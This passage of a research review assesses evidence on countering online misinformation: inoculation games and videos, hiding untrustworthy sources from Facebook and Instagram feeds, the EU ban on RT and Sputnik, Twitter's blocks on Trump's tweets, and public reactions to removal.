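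The *Tetris* experiment, by Basol and colleagues, used true headlines as obscure as the false ones, such as a report of low television ratings for the Super Bowl. The original article did not report how people rated the true headlines. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of Canadian students repeat the experiment with more true items and 353 participants in total. Like Treatment B in the earlier example, playing *Bad News* lowered belief in both kinds of tweet, by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. The data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones than if it had one.

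Supporters of inoculation responded by changing the game and by collecting more data. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told players whether their judgements were right. In their largest experiment with *Bad News*, players who did the exercises made a tiny gain in sensitivity of 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve. The exercises also roughly halved the shift towards doubt.

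### Why the pooled analyses disagree

Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved sensitivity without making people more doubtful overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants in a network meta-analysis, which compares treatments never tested side by side by measuring each against a common comparison group. It reports that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more doubtful but did not improve sensitivity. Only a financial incentive improved sensitivity without adding doubt, which suggests that some mistakes come from a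 lack of effort.

The two analyses cover different treatments. The network meta-analysis mostly covers other kinds of prebunking, and only 2,711 of its participants had received inoculation alone, so it is weaker evidence against inoculation than its total number of participants suggests. Simchon and colleagues looked only at inoculation, and included videos as well as games. In the video experiments described above, participants separated posts that used a technique from posts that didn't, which is easier to teach in 90 seconds than separating true news from false. Participants could really improve at that task without getting better at judging news.

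In most of the experiments that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, sensitivity rose slightly after the game, but the groups were too small to distinguish a slight rise from chance. Pooling data from tens of thousands of people can detect such a gain, but it can also pick up the effect of a small flaw that many experiments share. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so unrealistic test items could have affected them all. Stafford also notes that an independent study by Hoes and colleagues found more scepticism without better judgement.

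Two studies of Indian participants show how much the choice of headlines can matter. Iyengar and colleagues found an unusually large gain in sensitivity from *Bad News*, 0.45 standard deviations, among 1,002 participants. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game* (2025), Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 participants and swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Neither sensitivity nor bias changed significantly. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of 0.3, but the study could easily have missed one of 0.1.

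The videos therefore probably help people recognize the technique they teach. *Bad News* probably does little to help people tell true news from false, and in several experiments it made them doubt both.

### Behaviour in a feed

Participants in these experiments were asked to judge a post, whereas people scrolling through a feed have to remember the lesson unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether they do, using the emotional-language video in four experiments with 3,832 participants. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like or share posts as usual. Partway through, they watched either the inoculation video or an unrelated one, then carried on scrolling.

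When the feed contained real tweets, the video did not reduce likes or shares of emotional ones. This could be reasonable, because a tweet can be emotional without being manipulative. But the video also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained the invented posts from the original video experiments, with all five techniques mixed together. It reduced sharing only when every manipulative post used emotional language, and then by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply the lesson when other content competes for their attention.

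McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, got more encouraging results in another simulated feed. They showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in Britain and compared inoculation with "false" tags. Both reduced engagement with the posts, inoculation more than tags. This is a rare direct comparison between two of the four responses, but it measured engagement, not belief.

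The largest trial of actual sharing took place on Twitter. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements in 2021 and 2022 aimed at followers of accounts that had posted tweets flagged as misleading. One group was meant to see a 30-second version of the emotional-language video, and the other a video about how children learn. The researchers preregistered their predictions.

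Neither campaign produced the predicted changes in what people posted or retweeted. In the first, 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. The researchers also invited these users to take the test from the earlier laboratory experiments, and those who had been sent the inoculation video did no better. Only 68 people gave usable answers, so that result is very weak evidence.

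The sharing result is also hard to interpret, because most people in the inoculation group never saw the video. To protect privacy, Twitter aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list, and about a quarter of those watched. At most 7.5% of the group therefore saw the video, and nobody knows which users they were. If the video had cut its viewers' sharing of unreliable links by a fifth, the group's total would have fallen by only about 1.5%. Roozenbeek and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the video has no effect. They also found that changing the period they analysed by a few hours could make significant effects appear, vanish or change direction, which is a reason for caution about field studies that report only one period.

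Even a perfectly delivered video might have little effect on sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that most people who share misinformation seem to do so for political reasons or out of habit, and a lesson in spotting tricks is unlikely to stop them. Lees and colleagues tested a quiz about recognising trolls on Twitter users, who then retweeted less of everything for a week.

### Decay and booster sessions

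Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested the climate text, *Bad News* and the emotional-language video, and gave some people a booster session after eight or nine days. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better inoculated people did than a control group. The outcomes differ between rows, so only changes within a row are comparable.

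| | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Emotional-language video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The game had the largest immediate effect, but that effect faded the most. It was measured only by ratings of misleading posts, so part of what faded may have been a general distrust of posts. The climate text's effect lasted longer, perhaps because people had to remember only one argument and then saw the exact petition it had prepared them for. The video kept about three quarters of its small initial effect, although an earlier experiment by Capewell and colleagues found that the same video's effect was already fading within 48 hours.

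Maertens and colleagues tested three boosters for the video to find out why inoculation wears off. McGuire's theory stresses that feeling threatened motivates people to defend their beliefs, so if inoculation wears off because motivation fades, a reminder of the danger should restore the effect. A video that only repeated the warning produced an effect of 0.26, hardly better than no booster, and did not make people more motivated. A video that explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, without the warning, raised the effect to 0.44. Showing the original video again produced an effect of only 0.25, even though it improved people's memory of the lesson about as much as the explanation did. Across the experiments, people who remembered more of the lesson resisted manipulation better. A short test right after the lesson also seemed to help the effect last.

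### What inoculation has to anticipate

A lesson learned through inoculation can apply to posts that nobody has checked, whereas removal, labels and rebuttals all require someone to find an item and judge it. It can also apply to posts that contain no false statement. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of ways to help people cope with online manipulation, recommends inoculation particularly where fact-checking is expensive or unavailable.

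But the teacher has to predict the technique. The headline about the "healthy" doctor who died after a vaccination suggested that the vaccination caused the death because it came first. Neither the five videos nor the six badges in *Bad News* cover that inference. A lesson about it would be easy to make, but manipulators can watch the lessons too and choose a technique they leave out. Some evidence suggests that protection extends beyond the examples in a lesson. Lewandowsky and Yesilada found that their inoculation videos made people more resistant to both Islamist and Islamophobic material. Roozenbeek and colleagues' video experiments could not test whether learning one technique helps people resist another.

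Legitimate messages use some of the same techniques as manipulative ones. A charity may describe a famine in emotional language because the famine is terrible, and a doctor may offer two options because there are only two. People who have learned to treat these features as warning signs still have to judge whether each message is manipulative.

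## Removing untrustworthy sources from Facebook and Instagram feeds

Removal, unlike inoculation, does not depend on readers to spot manipulation. Survey experiments approximate removal with a group that never sees a false claim. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested it on real feeds. For three months around the 2020 American presidential election, they hid posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation and found no measurable change in people's beliefs or attitudes. This is strong evidence that hiding a few such posts a day has little effect on beliefs or attitudes within three months, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of removal.

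### How the experiment worked

The experiment was part of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics. The researchers counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for misinformation, based on fact-checkers' ratings. The sources were Pages (the public profiles of organisations and public figures), groups and websites on Facebook, and public accounts on Instagram.

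Fact-checkers could review only a small part of what people posted. In a 2026 commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney, misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu writes that Meta's partners published roughly 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software then matched their verdicts to other posts, and Meta labelled about 180 million pieces of content that year.

Nearly 16,000 users agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers hid posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of a randomly chosen half and left the other half's unchanged. Because the split was random, any later difference between the groups beyond chance would be an effect of the removal.

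The treatment hid posts based on their source rather than their individual claims, so it hid accurate posts from websites with two strikes and left false posts from websites with one strike visible.

Exposure to these sources in the feed fell by about 70% on both platforms. Total views fell less, probably because people can also open a page or group directly. According to the advertising trade publication AdNews in *STUDY* (2026), the average participant's daily views of these sources fell by about 54% on each platform, to 2.6 on Facebook (down from 5.6) and 10.6 on Instagram (down from 22.9). The treated group still saw almost half as much of this material as it otherwise would have, so it was not a baseline of people with no exposure.

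### Who saw untrustworthy sources

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also measured exposure among all active adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the United States. The median user saw very little of this material.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Adult accounts in the United States | 231 million | 200 million |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
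| Users who accounted for about 80% of all exposure | 23% (53 million) | 11% (22 million) |
| Untrustworthy sources' share of what the most exposed 2.5% of users saw | 14% or more | 10% or more |

On Facebook, the most exposed 23% of users saw about 13 times as much content from untrustworthy sources per person as the other 77%. Among the most exposed 2.5%, untrustworthy sources accounted for roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups. Most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or other people's reposts.

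This agrees with an earlier review of the evidence, in which Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) found that exposure to false and inflammatory content was low on average and concentrated among a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to look for it. But 53 million accounts are too many to call a fringe, and a low median is not reassuring if harm comes from the people with the most exposure.

### No measurable effect on beliefs

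The researchers chose ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, discernment, political polarisation, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. The treatment had no statistically significant effect on any of them, and the researchers found no effect among the people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand.

Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, attributes the result to who sees this material. In the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media*, she says that most people have little interest in politics and see little political information, while those who encounter untrustworthy sources already hold firm views and may seek out material that supports them. If so, these posts mostly repeat what their readers already believe, so hiding them for three months would leave those beliefs in place.

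Observational evidence also suggests that social media has limited effects on judgement. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) analysed two large surveys that followed Americans over time, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, and records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. People chose how much to use each platform, so this study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment. It also measured use of each platform as a whole, including accurate news that could offset the effect of falsehoods.

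Some commentators have taken the null result as a case against removal. The Washington Post's editorial *U.S. democracy doesn’t require the truth police* (2026) argues that the experiment shows how little misinformation matters, and that the best answer to false speech is more speech. But the experiment did not test the effect of more speech. It also does not support the editorial's claim that suppressing unpopular ideas usually backfires, because polarisation and trust in the media did not measurably worsen. A public ban, however, is much more conspicuous than hiding posts from individual feeds and could produce a different reaction.

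### Three posts out of 250

The treatment removed only a small part of what participants saw. According to Rizoiu, it hid about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, and 12 of roughly 1,050 on Instagram. Over 91 days, that is about 270 posts on Facebook. Some of them would have been accurate or unrelated to politics, since the treatment hid everything from a source with two strikes.

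In survey experiments, seeing one false claim raised belief in it by only a few points on average, even when the researchers asked about it within minutes. Hiding posts in the feed experiment could affect survey answers only if those posts concerned the claims the researchers asked about and would have changed participants' minds until the survey. Participants could also hear the same claims from relatives or on television.

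By a rough calculation, if each group had 8,000 people and half of them believed a claim, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.5 percentage points. Accounting for people's earlier answers would narrow the margin, and analysing Facebook and Instagram separately would widen it. The experiment could easily miss a real effect of half a point, which would amount to more than a million accounts out of Facebook's 231 million.

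The treatment removed many more posts from the feeds of the most exposed people. Someone who viewed 250 posts a day, 14% of them from untrustworthy sources, would have seen 35 such posts, and the treatment might have removed about 20. An effect should be easiest to find among these users, but there were few of them. If participants resembled Facebook users in general, only about 400 of 16,000 would be in the most exposed 2.5%. With 200 in each group, the margin of error in the same calculation rises to about 10 points. The researchers' group of heavy consumers may have been larger than this, but Rizoiu notes that the estimates for it were less precise, so they do not support the conclusion that removal has no effect on the people who see the most misinformation.

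Participants were also volunteers, and people deeply suspicious of Facebook or of researchers may have been less willing to sign up. Those people may also see the most content from untrustworthy sources.

### Emergency measures during the election

Another criticism is that Meta changed Facebook's ranking algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, it made 63 temporary changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used data from Meta on views of more than a thousand news outlets to estimate the effect of these changes. They found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower after 3 November 2020.

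Bagchi and colleagues were criticising a companion experiment by Guess and colleagues, which ran over the same three months. It compared Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found that people saw less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed. The emergency measures were a serious problem for that comparison because they changed the algorithm being tested. Readers could have credited Facebook's usual algorithm with an improvement that came partly from temporary safeguards.

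The removal experiment is less vulnerable because the measures, provided they affected both groups, reduced the amount of material left to remove without making the comparison unfair. If they had cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, the treatment would have removed about four posts a day without them, instead of three. But they applied for only about the last seven of the thirteen weeks, so they explain little of the null result if all posts matter equally. They explain more if the posts they suppressed, such as claims of a stolen election, were the ones most likely to change people's minds.

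The 24% estimate is uncertain. Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the measures, and Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources by an outside website's ratings, not by Meta's strikes. They suggest that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

Meta's part in the research is a separate concern. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of such collaborations, objects that academics had to rely on the company's own classifications and data, and that the project's original publications did not mention the emergency measures. Twelve of the removal study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, although Meta paid for recruitment and data collection. An independent evaluator of the wider project nevertheless described it as "independence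 by permission". Random assignment and choosing outcomes in advance make it hard to produce a null result by selective reporting, but they do not protect against a narrow definition of "untrustworthy".

### Changing one feed and changing everyone's

The experiment changed the feeds of about 8,000 people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users, so the sources it hid kept nearly all their audience and had no reason to change what they published.

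A platform-wide policy could change how untrustworthy sources behave. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what to post from which messages ranking rewards, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. By the same reasoning, untrustworthy sources hidden from every Facebook user might lose income and publish less, or start again under new names. People would also hear fewer of these sources' claims from friends who had read them. An experiment on individual feeds cannot detect these effects, which could make a platform-wide policy more or less effective than the experiment suggests.

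The results are also a poor guide to what happens when a platform stops moderating and many more posts from untrustworthy sources arrive. The study removed three posts a day from feeds that were already moderated, at a time when Meta penalised repeat offenders. Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the strike system that the researchers relied on no longer operates there. According to AdNews, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say the findings offer limited guidance about ending fact-checking and warn that exposure could rise considerably without formal enforcement.

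### Misleading vaccine stories that fact-checkers did not flag

Removal can affect only what moderators detect. Rizoiu points out that the low exposure figures cover detected repeat offenders and treat everything else as trustworthy. Government influence operations, for instance, rotate accounts to avoid detection. To show how much fact-checkers can miss, Rizoiu cites the estimate, mentioned earlier, that unflagged vaccine content had 46 times the impact of flagged content.

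That estimate comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, which Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They defined a post's impact as the number of people who saw it multiplied by its effect on each of them. To measure the effect, they tested 130 vaccine-related headlines on a total of 18,725 survey participants, asking whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers used this relationship, with ratings from ordinary people and language-processing software, to predict the effects of 13,206 links that Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021, then weighted each prediction by the link's number of views.

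The difference in impact between flagged misinformation and unflagged content that cast doubt on vaccines came almost entirely from how many people saw each. In the surveys, headlines with false claims lowered intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota. Flagged links received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.04 views per user. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of roughly 0.06 points for the average user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. Their estimate for the unflagged content was 2.28 points, about 46 times as large.

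The headline about the "healthy" doctor who died after a vaccination received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the links that fact-checkers flagged combined. If each view lowered the viewer's intention to get vaccinated by just 0.2 points, the headline would have had as much impact as all the flagged links.

These figures are predictions, not measured changes in vaccination. They depend on the assumptions that a headline has the same effect in a busy feed as in a survey, and that the effects of many headlines add up. In an exploratory analysis, Allen, Watts and Rand also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged content. That estimate depends on the further assumption that people act on their intentions. The ratio of 46 is less sensitive to these problems because a general overestimate would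 inflate both of the numbers it compares. But the ratio applies only to vaccine content on Facebook, and may be quite different for elections.

Hiding disreputable sources would have done little about this content. Websites rated as having low credibility received 5.1% of the views of vaccine-related links, MIT Sloan reports, and several of the links with the greatest impact came from mainstream news organisations. (The 5.1% is a share of all vaccine links, including favourable ones, so these websites' share of the sceptical content was probably higher.)

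The estimates are also compatible with the null result in the feed experiment. If flagged vaccine posts lowered the average user's intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 points, removing them all would raise it by the same amount, and an experiment with 16,000 people would have almost no chance of detecting that. It would have a good chance of detecting the 2.28 points attributed to unflagged content. The results therefore suggest that moderators were removing the wrong material at least as much as they suggest that exposure is harmless.

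### Removing advertisements or the whole platform

Low exposure to untrustworthy sources cannot be the whole explanation, because the same collaboration also tried removing much more. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election and compared them with users paid to leave for one week. In an experiment published in 2026, they also tested removing political advertisements before the election. Guess and colleagues removed reposts from Facebook users' feeds and tested a chronological feed, which changed the order of everything people saw.

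None of these changes had much short-term effect on political attitudes. Wojcieszak says the algorithm changes in the project's experiments had a large effect on what people saw and did in their feeds, but did not influence their political opinions.

These results make it less likely that the removal experiment failed only because it removed so little. People who leave Facebook avoid all the misinformation in their feeds, including whatever fact-checkers missed. But they also lose the accurate news and corrections they would have seen there, which could offset some of the benefit. Attitudes are also harder to change than factual beliefs. Someone can learn that a story about a candidate is false and still dislike the candidate as much as before, as participants in the survey experiments on corrections usually did.

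Some feed experiments have found effects. Clementson cites an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in which the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. In another experiment on X, changing the ranking of posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents altered how people felt about the other party. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses that experiment and explains that researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to test its features but rarely get it.

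### Hiding political leaders' posts on X

A removal experiment on X did improve people's beliefs. For *The Elite Effect* (2026), Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues used their own mobile app to change what participants saw on X. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary timeline, one without posts by political leaders and other political elites, or one that also left out posts mentioning those elites. Participants kept following the same accounts and scrolled as usual.

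Both treatments reduced exposure to low-credibility and highly partisan material, and the broader one reduced it more. Participants also reshared much less of this material, became less susceptible to misinformation and held more accurate factual beliefs.

The contrast with the Facebook and Instagram experiment has several possible explanations. The benefit of removing something depends roughly on three factors:

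benefit of removal = views prevented × average effect of each view × share of views not replaced from elsewhere

The first two come from Allen, Watts and Rand's definition of impact. The third accounts for people who hear the same claim from another source. If any of the three is close to zero, removal achieves little.

On Facebook, the treatment prevented few views for most people. Each view probably had a small average effect too, because most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow and that many of them already agreed with. Other sources could also supply the same claims. Political leaders probably reach a broader audience, including people who are undecided about a particular claim, and their supporters may accept a claim because a leader made it. Leaders' statements also prompt many other people to discuss them. Removing posts that mention leaders also removes much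 of that discussion, so fewer of the lost views are replaced.

This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. Hiding leaders' posts also changed how much low-credibility and partisan material people saw, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes. The Facebook and Instagram result suggests that removing low-credibility sources alone would not be enough, but the experiments took place on different platforms in different years. An experiment that hid leaders' posts from some people and untrustworthy websites from others, on the same platform at the same time, would separate the two effects.

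Hiding leaders' posts also has a drawback that a test of factual beliefs would not detect. Voters need to know what their leaders say, including when it is false, to decide whether to keep them in office. A person who never sees a president's false claim is less likely to believe it, but also less able to hold the president responsible for it.

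## The European Union's ban on Russian state media and Twitter's blocks on election posts

Governments and platforms often remove material publicly, whereas the feed experiments removed posts quietly from individual people's feeds. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik. After the ban, people in the EU posted fewer pro-Russian tweets, and other Twitter accounts did not fill the gap in the first two weeks. In the weeks around the 2020 American election, Twitter stopped people from reposting some of President Donald Trump's tweets. This kept those tweets from spreading on Twitter, but copies spread widely on other platforms. In both cases, researchers measured only posts and reactions to them, not changes in people's beliefs.

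### Measuring the effect of the EU ban

The ban covered television, radio, satellite, cable, internet providers and social media. On Twitter, people in the EU could no longer see the outlets' posts, while people in Switzerland and the United Kingdom still could. The British government introduced its own ban on 18 March, which left about two weeks for a comparison.

Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026) used those two weeks in *Censorship in Democracy*, which analysed 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. "Pro-Russian" here means supporting, justifying or matching Russia's interests in the war, so it includes sincere opinions as well as propaganda. A second measure, based on how closely a tweet's wording resembled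 that of Russian or Ukrainian government accounts, gave similar results.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the ban with everything else that happened in the first weeks of the war, such as the arrival of refugees. The researchers therefore compared EU users with users in the two other countries. They also separated "connected" users, who had interacted with RT or Sputnik or with someone who had, from everyone else. About 6% of users were connected. The main estimate combines these comparisons:

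effect = (change among connected EU users ÷ change among unconnected EU users) ÷ (the same ratio outside the EU)

Suppose that pro-Russian tweets fall to 75% of their earlier level among connected EU users and to 90% among unconnected EU users. Outside the EU, they rise to 105% among connected users and stay at 100% among unconnected users. The result is (0.75 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (1.05 ÷ 1.00), or about 0.79, a fall of 21%. These divisions cancel out anything that affected all EU users equally or all connected users equally.

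| Tweets | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Pro-Russian tweets by connected EU users | −21.7% |
| Pro-Russian tweets by all EU users | −13.6% |
| All tweets about the war by EU users | −6.7% (not significant at the 5% level) |

Only the first row uses the full comparison; the others compare EU users with users elsewhere. Connected EU users had been posting about one pro-Russian tweet every two days, so a fall of 21.7% means roughly one fewer every nine days. In a 2025 version of the study, the estimated fall was 10.9%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

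The 13.6% figure depends on the stronger assumption that opinion inside and outside the EU would have changed in the same way without the ban. Several checks support this. Anti-Russian tweets did not change systematically when the ban began, and the researchers found no effect when they pretended that it had begun five days earlier. The fall was also much larger among users close to the outlets (about 22%) than among more distant ones (about 8%), whereas a general turn against Russia should have affected both groups.

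However, without France, the estimate for connected users shrinks to about 10% and is no longer statistically significant. Mentions of RT and Sputnik also rose by about a third outside the EU. If the outlets focused on audiences they could still reach, pro-Russian posting there may have increased, which would make the fall in the EU look larger than it was.

### Whether other accounts replaced RT and Sputnik

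The ban could have had little effect if other accounts had supplied the same material. Caesmann and colleagues examined regular suppliers, users who had posted pro-Russian tweets on at least four of the eight days before the ban. These users were well placed to take over the outlets' audience, but they posted 14.5% fewer pro-Russian tweets afterwards. The most active suppliers did not attract significantly more likes, replies or retweets per tweet. The Russian state news agency TASS also did not detectably increase its pro-Russian output.

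Most of the fall came from tweets that did not mention the banned outlets. Only 356 users in the analysis had cited RT or Sputnik directly, so the 68% fall in their citations made little difference to the total. Pro-Russian tweets that never named the outlets fell by 13.1%.

The researchers' explanation is that RT and Sputnik had been setting the agenda. Each day the outlets chose stories and a way of presenting them, which other users could easily repeat. After the ban, EU users still covered as many topics per tweet, but the share of their tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%. Tweets resembling disinformation that an EU monitoring project had documented also became less common.

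Fear is another possible explanation. The fall among regular suppliers came entirely from those whose tweets had attracted the most engagement, and they may have worried that the authorities would act against them next. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations because both predict fewer tweets.

Two weeks is also a short time for a state to reorganise its propaganda or for an audience to find a new source. The ban covered every platform, which should have made moving elsewhere harder, but the study observed only Twitter. The study therefore provides good evidence that nobody quickly replaced the outlets on Twitter, but very little evidence about what happened later or on other services.

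### What the ban cost in public attitudes

Journalists' organisations objected to the ban from the start. The European Federation of Journalists warned that censorship could backfire among people who followed the outlets. But the EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022 as a proportionate restriction.

To test whether the ban had a downside, Caesmann and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment in July 2025 with 900 people in Germany, France and Italy. Everyone read about the EU's humanitarian and financial aid to Ukraine, and a randomly chosen half also read about the ban. Participants then said how far they agreed that the EU protects freedom of speech and the independence of the media.

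Those who had read about the ban scored 0.09 standard deviations lower on the two questions combined, a result that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.095). The effect was clearer for freedom of speech alone (p = 0.04) and absent for media independence. Trust in governments and EU institutions did not measurably change.

The reaction came mainly from the 182 people who placed themselves in the political centre, though the researchers had not planned to compare political groups. This is weak evidence of a small negative effect. The experiment also reminded participants of the ban three years after it began, when many probably already knew about it, so it cannot show how people felt in March 2022. A lower score may also be reasonable, because someone who learns that the EU has banned two broadcasters has a reason to think it protects speech less than they had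 supposed.

### Labels and blocks on Trump's tweets

Twitter used two measures against election misinformation in 2020. It labelled some tweets as disputed, with a link to more information, and prompted users to add a comment before retweeting them. In the two days after Election Day, Twitter labelled nine of Trump's tweets, according to FactCheck.org's *Trump Tweets Flagged by Twitter for Misinformation* (2020). The stricter measure was a block, which hid a tweet behind a warning and stopped people from liking, replying to or retweeting it, although they could still quote it.

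In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) followed 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, when Twitter suspended his account. Twitter labelled 303 of them and took no action on 830. The researchers classed the other 16 as blocked, including some that Trump had to delete before he could post again.

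The blocks, which usually came within an hour, almost completely stopped retweets on Twitter itself. For two hours, labelled tweets gained retweets at about the same rate as tweets with neither a label nor a block, but they then kept spreading for longer and ended up with more retweets. They also received the most likes.

The researchers then searched for the same messages on public Facebook and Instagram pages and on Reddit. Messages that Twitter had blocked appeared more often on these platforms than the others did. On Facebook, they appeared on pages with more followers and drew more reactions. On Reddit, they appeared in communities with over five times as many subscribers. On Instagram, they appeared in more posts, but each post drew the fewest reactions.

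### Why the comparison cannot show cause and effect

Twitter chose to act on the tweets most likely to cause trouble, which may also have been the ones people most wanted to share. This makes it hard to conclude that labels attract attention or that blocks drive people to repost a message elsewhere.

Suppose Trump's false claims about the vote would have averaged 100,000 retweets without a label, and the other political tweets 60,000. A label that prevented a quarter of retweets would reduce the first average to 75,000. The labelled tweets would still have spread further than the others, even though the label had worked well.

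The blocked tweets show signs of this problem. In their first hour, mostly before Twitter acted, they were already gaining retweets faster than the others. Messages that popular would probably have done well on Facebook and Reddit anyway. With only 16 blocked tweets, a few exceptional ones could also dominate the average. To measure the effect of blocking, Twitter would have had to choose at random which of several similar tweets to block.

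Sanderson and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish selection from a backlash. In NYU CSMaP's *Despite Warning Labels, Trump’s Election Misinformation Tweets Spread Widely Across Social Media* (2021), their co-author Megan Brown draws a narrower lesson, that action on one platform has limited impact when content can easily spread on others. The study supports her point to the extent that it shows Twitter's blocks did not contain the messages. It does not show displacement in the strict sense, meaning that the blocks caused people to post more copies elsewhere.

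The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to. The EU study found no replacement on the platform where the ban applied, while the Twitter study found copies of blocked posts on other platforms, which the blocks did not cover. The EU also acted against the outlets everywhere at once. Nobody has yet combined the two studies' strengths by following a ban across several platforms with a proper comparison group.

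### Reactance and the appeal of forbidden claims

People sometimes want something more because it is forbidden, an effect psychologists call reactance. A person who feels that a freedom has been taken away tries to regain it, for instance by seeking out the banned material or believing it more readily. If reactance is strong, a visible ban could make a claim more persuasive to people who still see it.

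Victoria Parker and colleagues tested the idea with claims about COVID-19 (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*). They showed 1,000 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, three headlines about the virus's possible laboratory origin, alternative treatments and vaccine risks. One group saw neutral versions, while the other saw versions saying that the truth was being kept from the public and that nobody was allowed to discuss it.

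Liberals found the headlines less attractive and less believable in the "forbidden" versions. Conservatives found the headlines more attractive and believable than liberals did, but about equally so in both versions. The gap between the groups therefore widened only because liberals became less receptive to the claims, which a simple theory of reactance does not predict.

In a second study, 390 people said what they would conclude if someone censored such information. Liberals tended to think it was probably false or harmful, so for them removal works somewhat like a warning label. Conservatives tended to think it was valuable and that powerful people were hiding it.

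A third study, with 973 participants, did find harm among conservatives. Participants read an invented article with figures that, when worked out as proportions, showed vaccination did not increase the risk of severe symptoms. Conservatives were more likely to misinterpret the figures if they had first seen a "forbidden" headline rather than a neutral one, but the headline made no such difference to liberals.

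All the claims appealed mainly to conservatives, so the experiments cannot show whether liberals would react the same way to the censorship of a claim they liked. Nobody actually removed anything either, so the experiments tested only the effect of a headline saying that a claim was censored. This is still useful, because a manipulator can say that a claim is forbidden whether or not it is. Real removals probably make such a statement easier to believe.

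### People who agree that a claim is false but not that it should go

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) tested whether removal would cause less resentment if everyone accepted the fact-checkers' verdicts. The study surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two headlines, one that suited each party, and read that independent fact-checkers had established that both were false.

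| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
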